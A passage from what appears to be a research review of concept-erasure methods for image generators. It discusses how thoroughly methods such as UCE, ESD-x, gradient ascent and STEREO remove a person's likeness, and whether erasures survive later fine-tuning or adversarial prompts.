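UCE and ESD-x both change only the cross-attention layers, so it makes sense that they mainly break the link from the name to the likeness. Gradient ascent and STEREO removed more of the concept but did much more damage to unrelated concepts. Even these two sometimes failed other tests, so passing one test doesn't prove that a concept is gone.

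These results may not carry over exactly to people. A model that has had Einstein erased must still draw other people, so it has to keep nearly everything it needs to draw him except the details that distinguish him. If his face reappears in a demanding test, it may come from leftover knowledge of Einstein or from a new combination of generic features. Running the same test on people the model never learned about would help distinguish these explanations. If their faces appeared just as easily, the test would be measuring the model's general ability to draw faces.

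Erasure may also not last. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that erased concepts can return when a model is trained further for a harmless purpose. It recommends testing whether a concept stays erased after later updates, instead of relying on a few images generated right after the edit.

There is less evidence for the newest generators. Grebe and colleagues did not test whether deliberate attempts could get around their erasures on FLUX. Kumar and colleagues remove concepts from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 by replacing the narrow layer that receives the text. Their method resisted prompts designed to defeat it, but they tested it on styles and objects, not people. The method also leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so whatever that network has learned about a face would still be in its weights.
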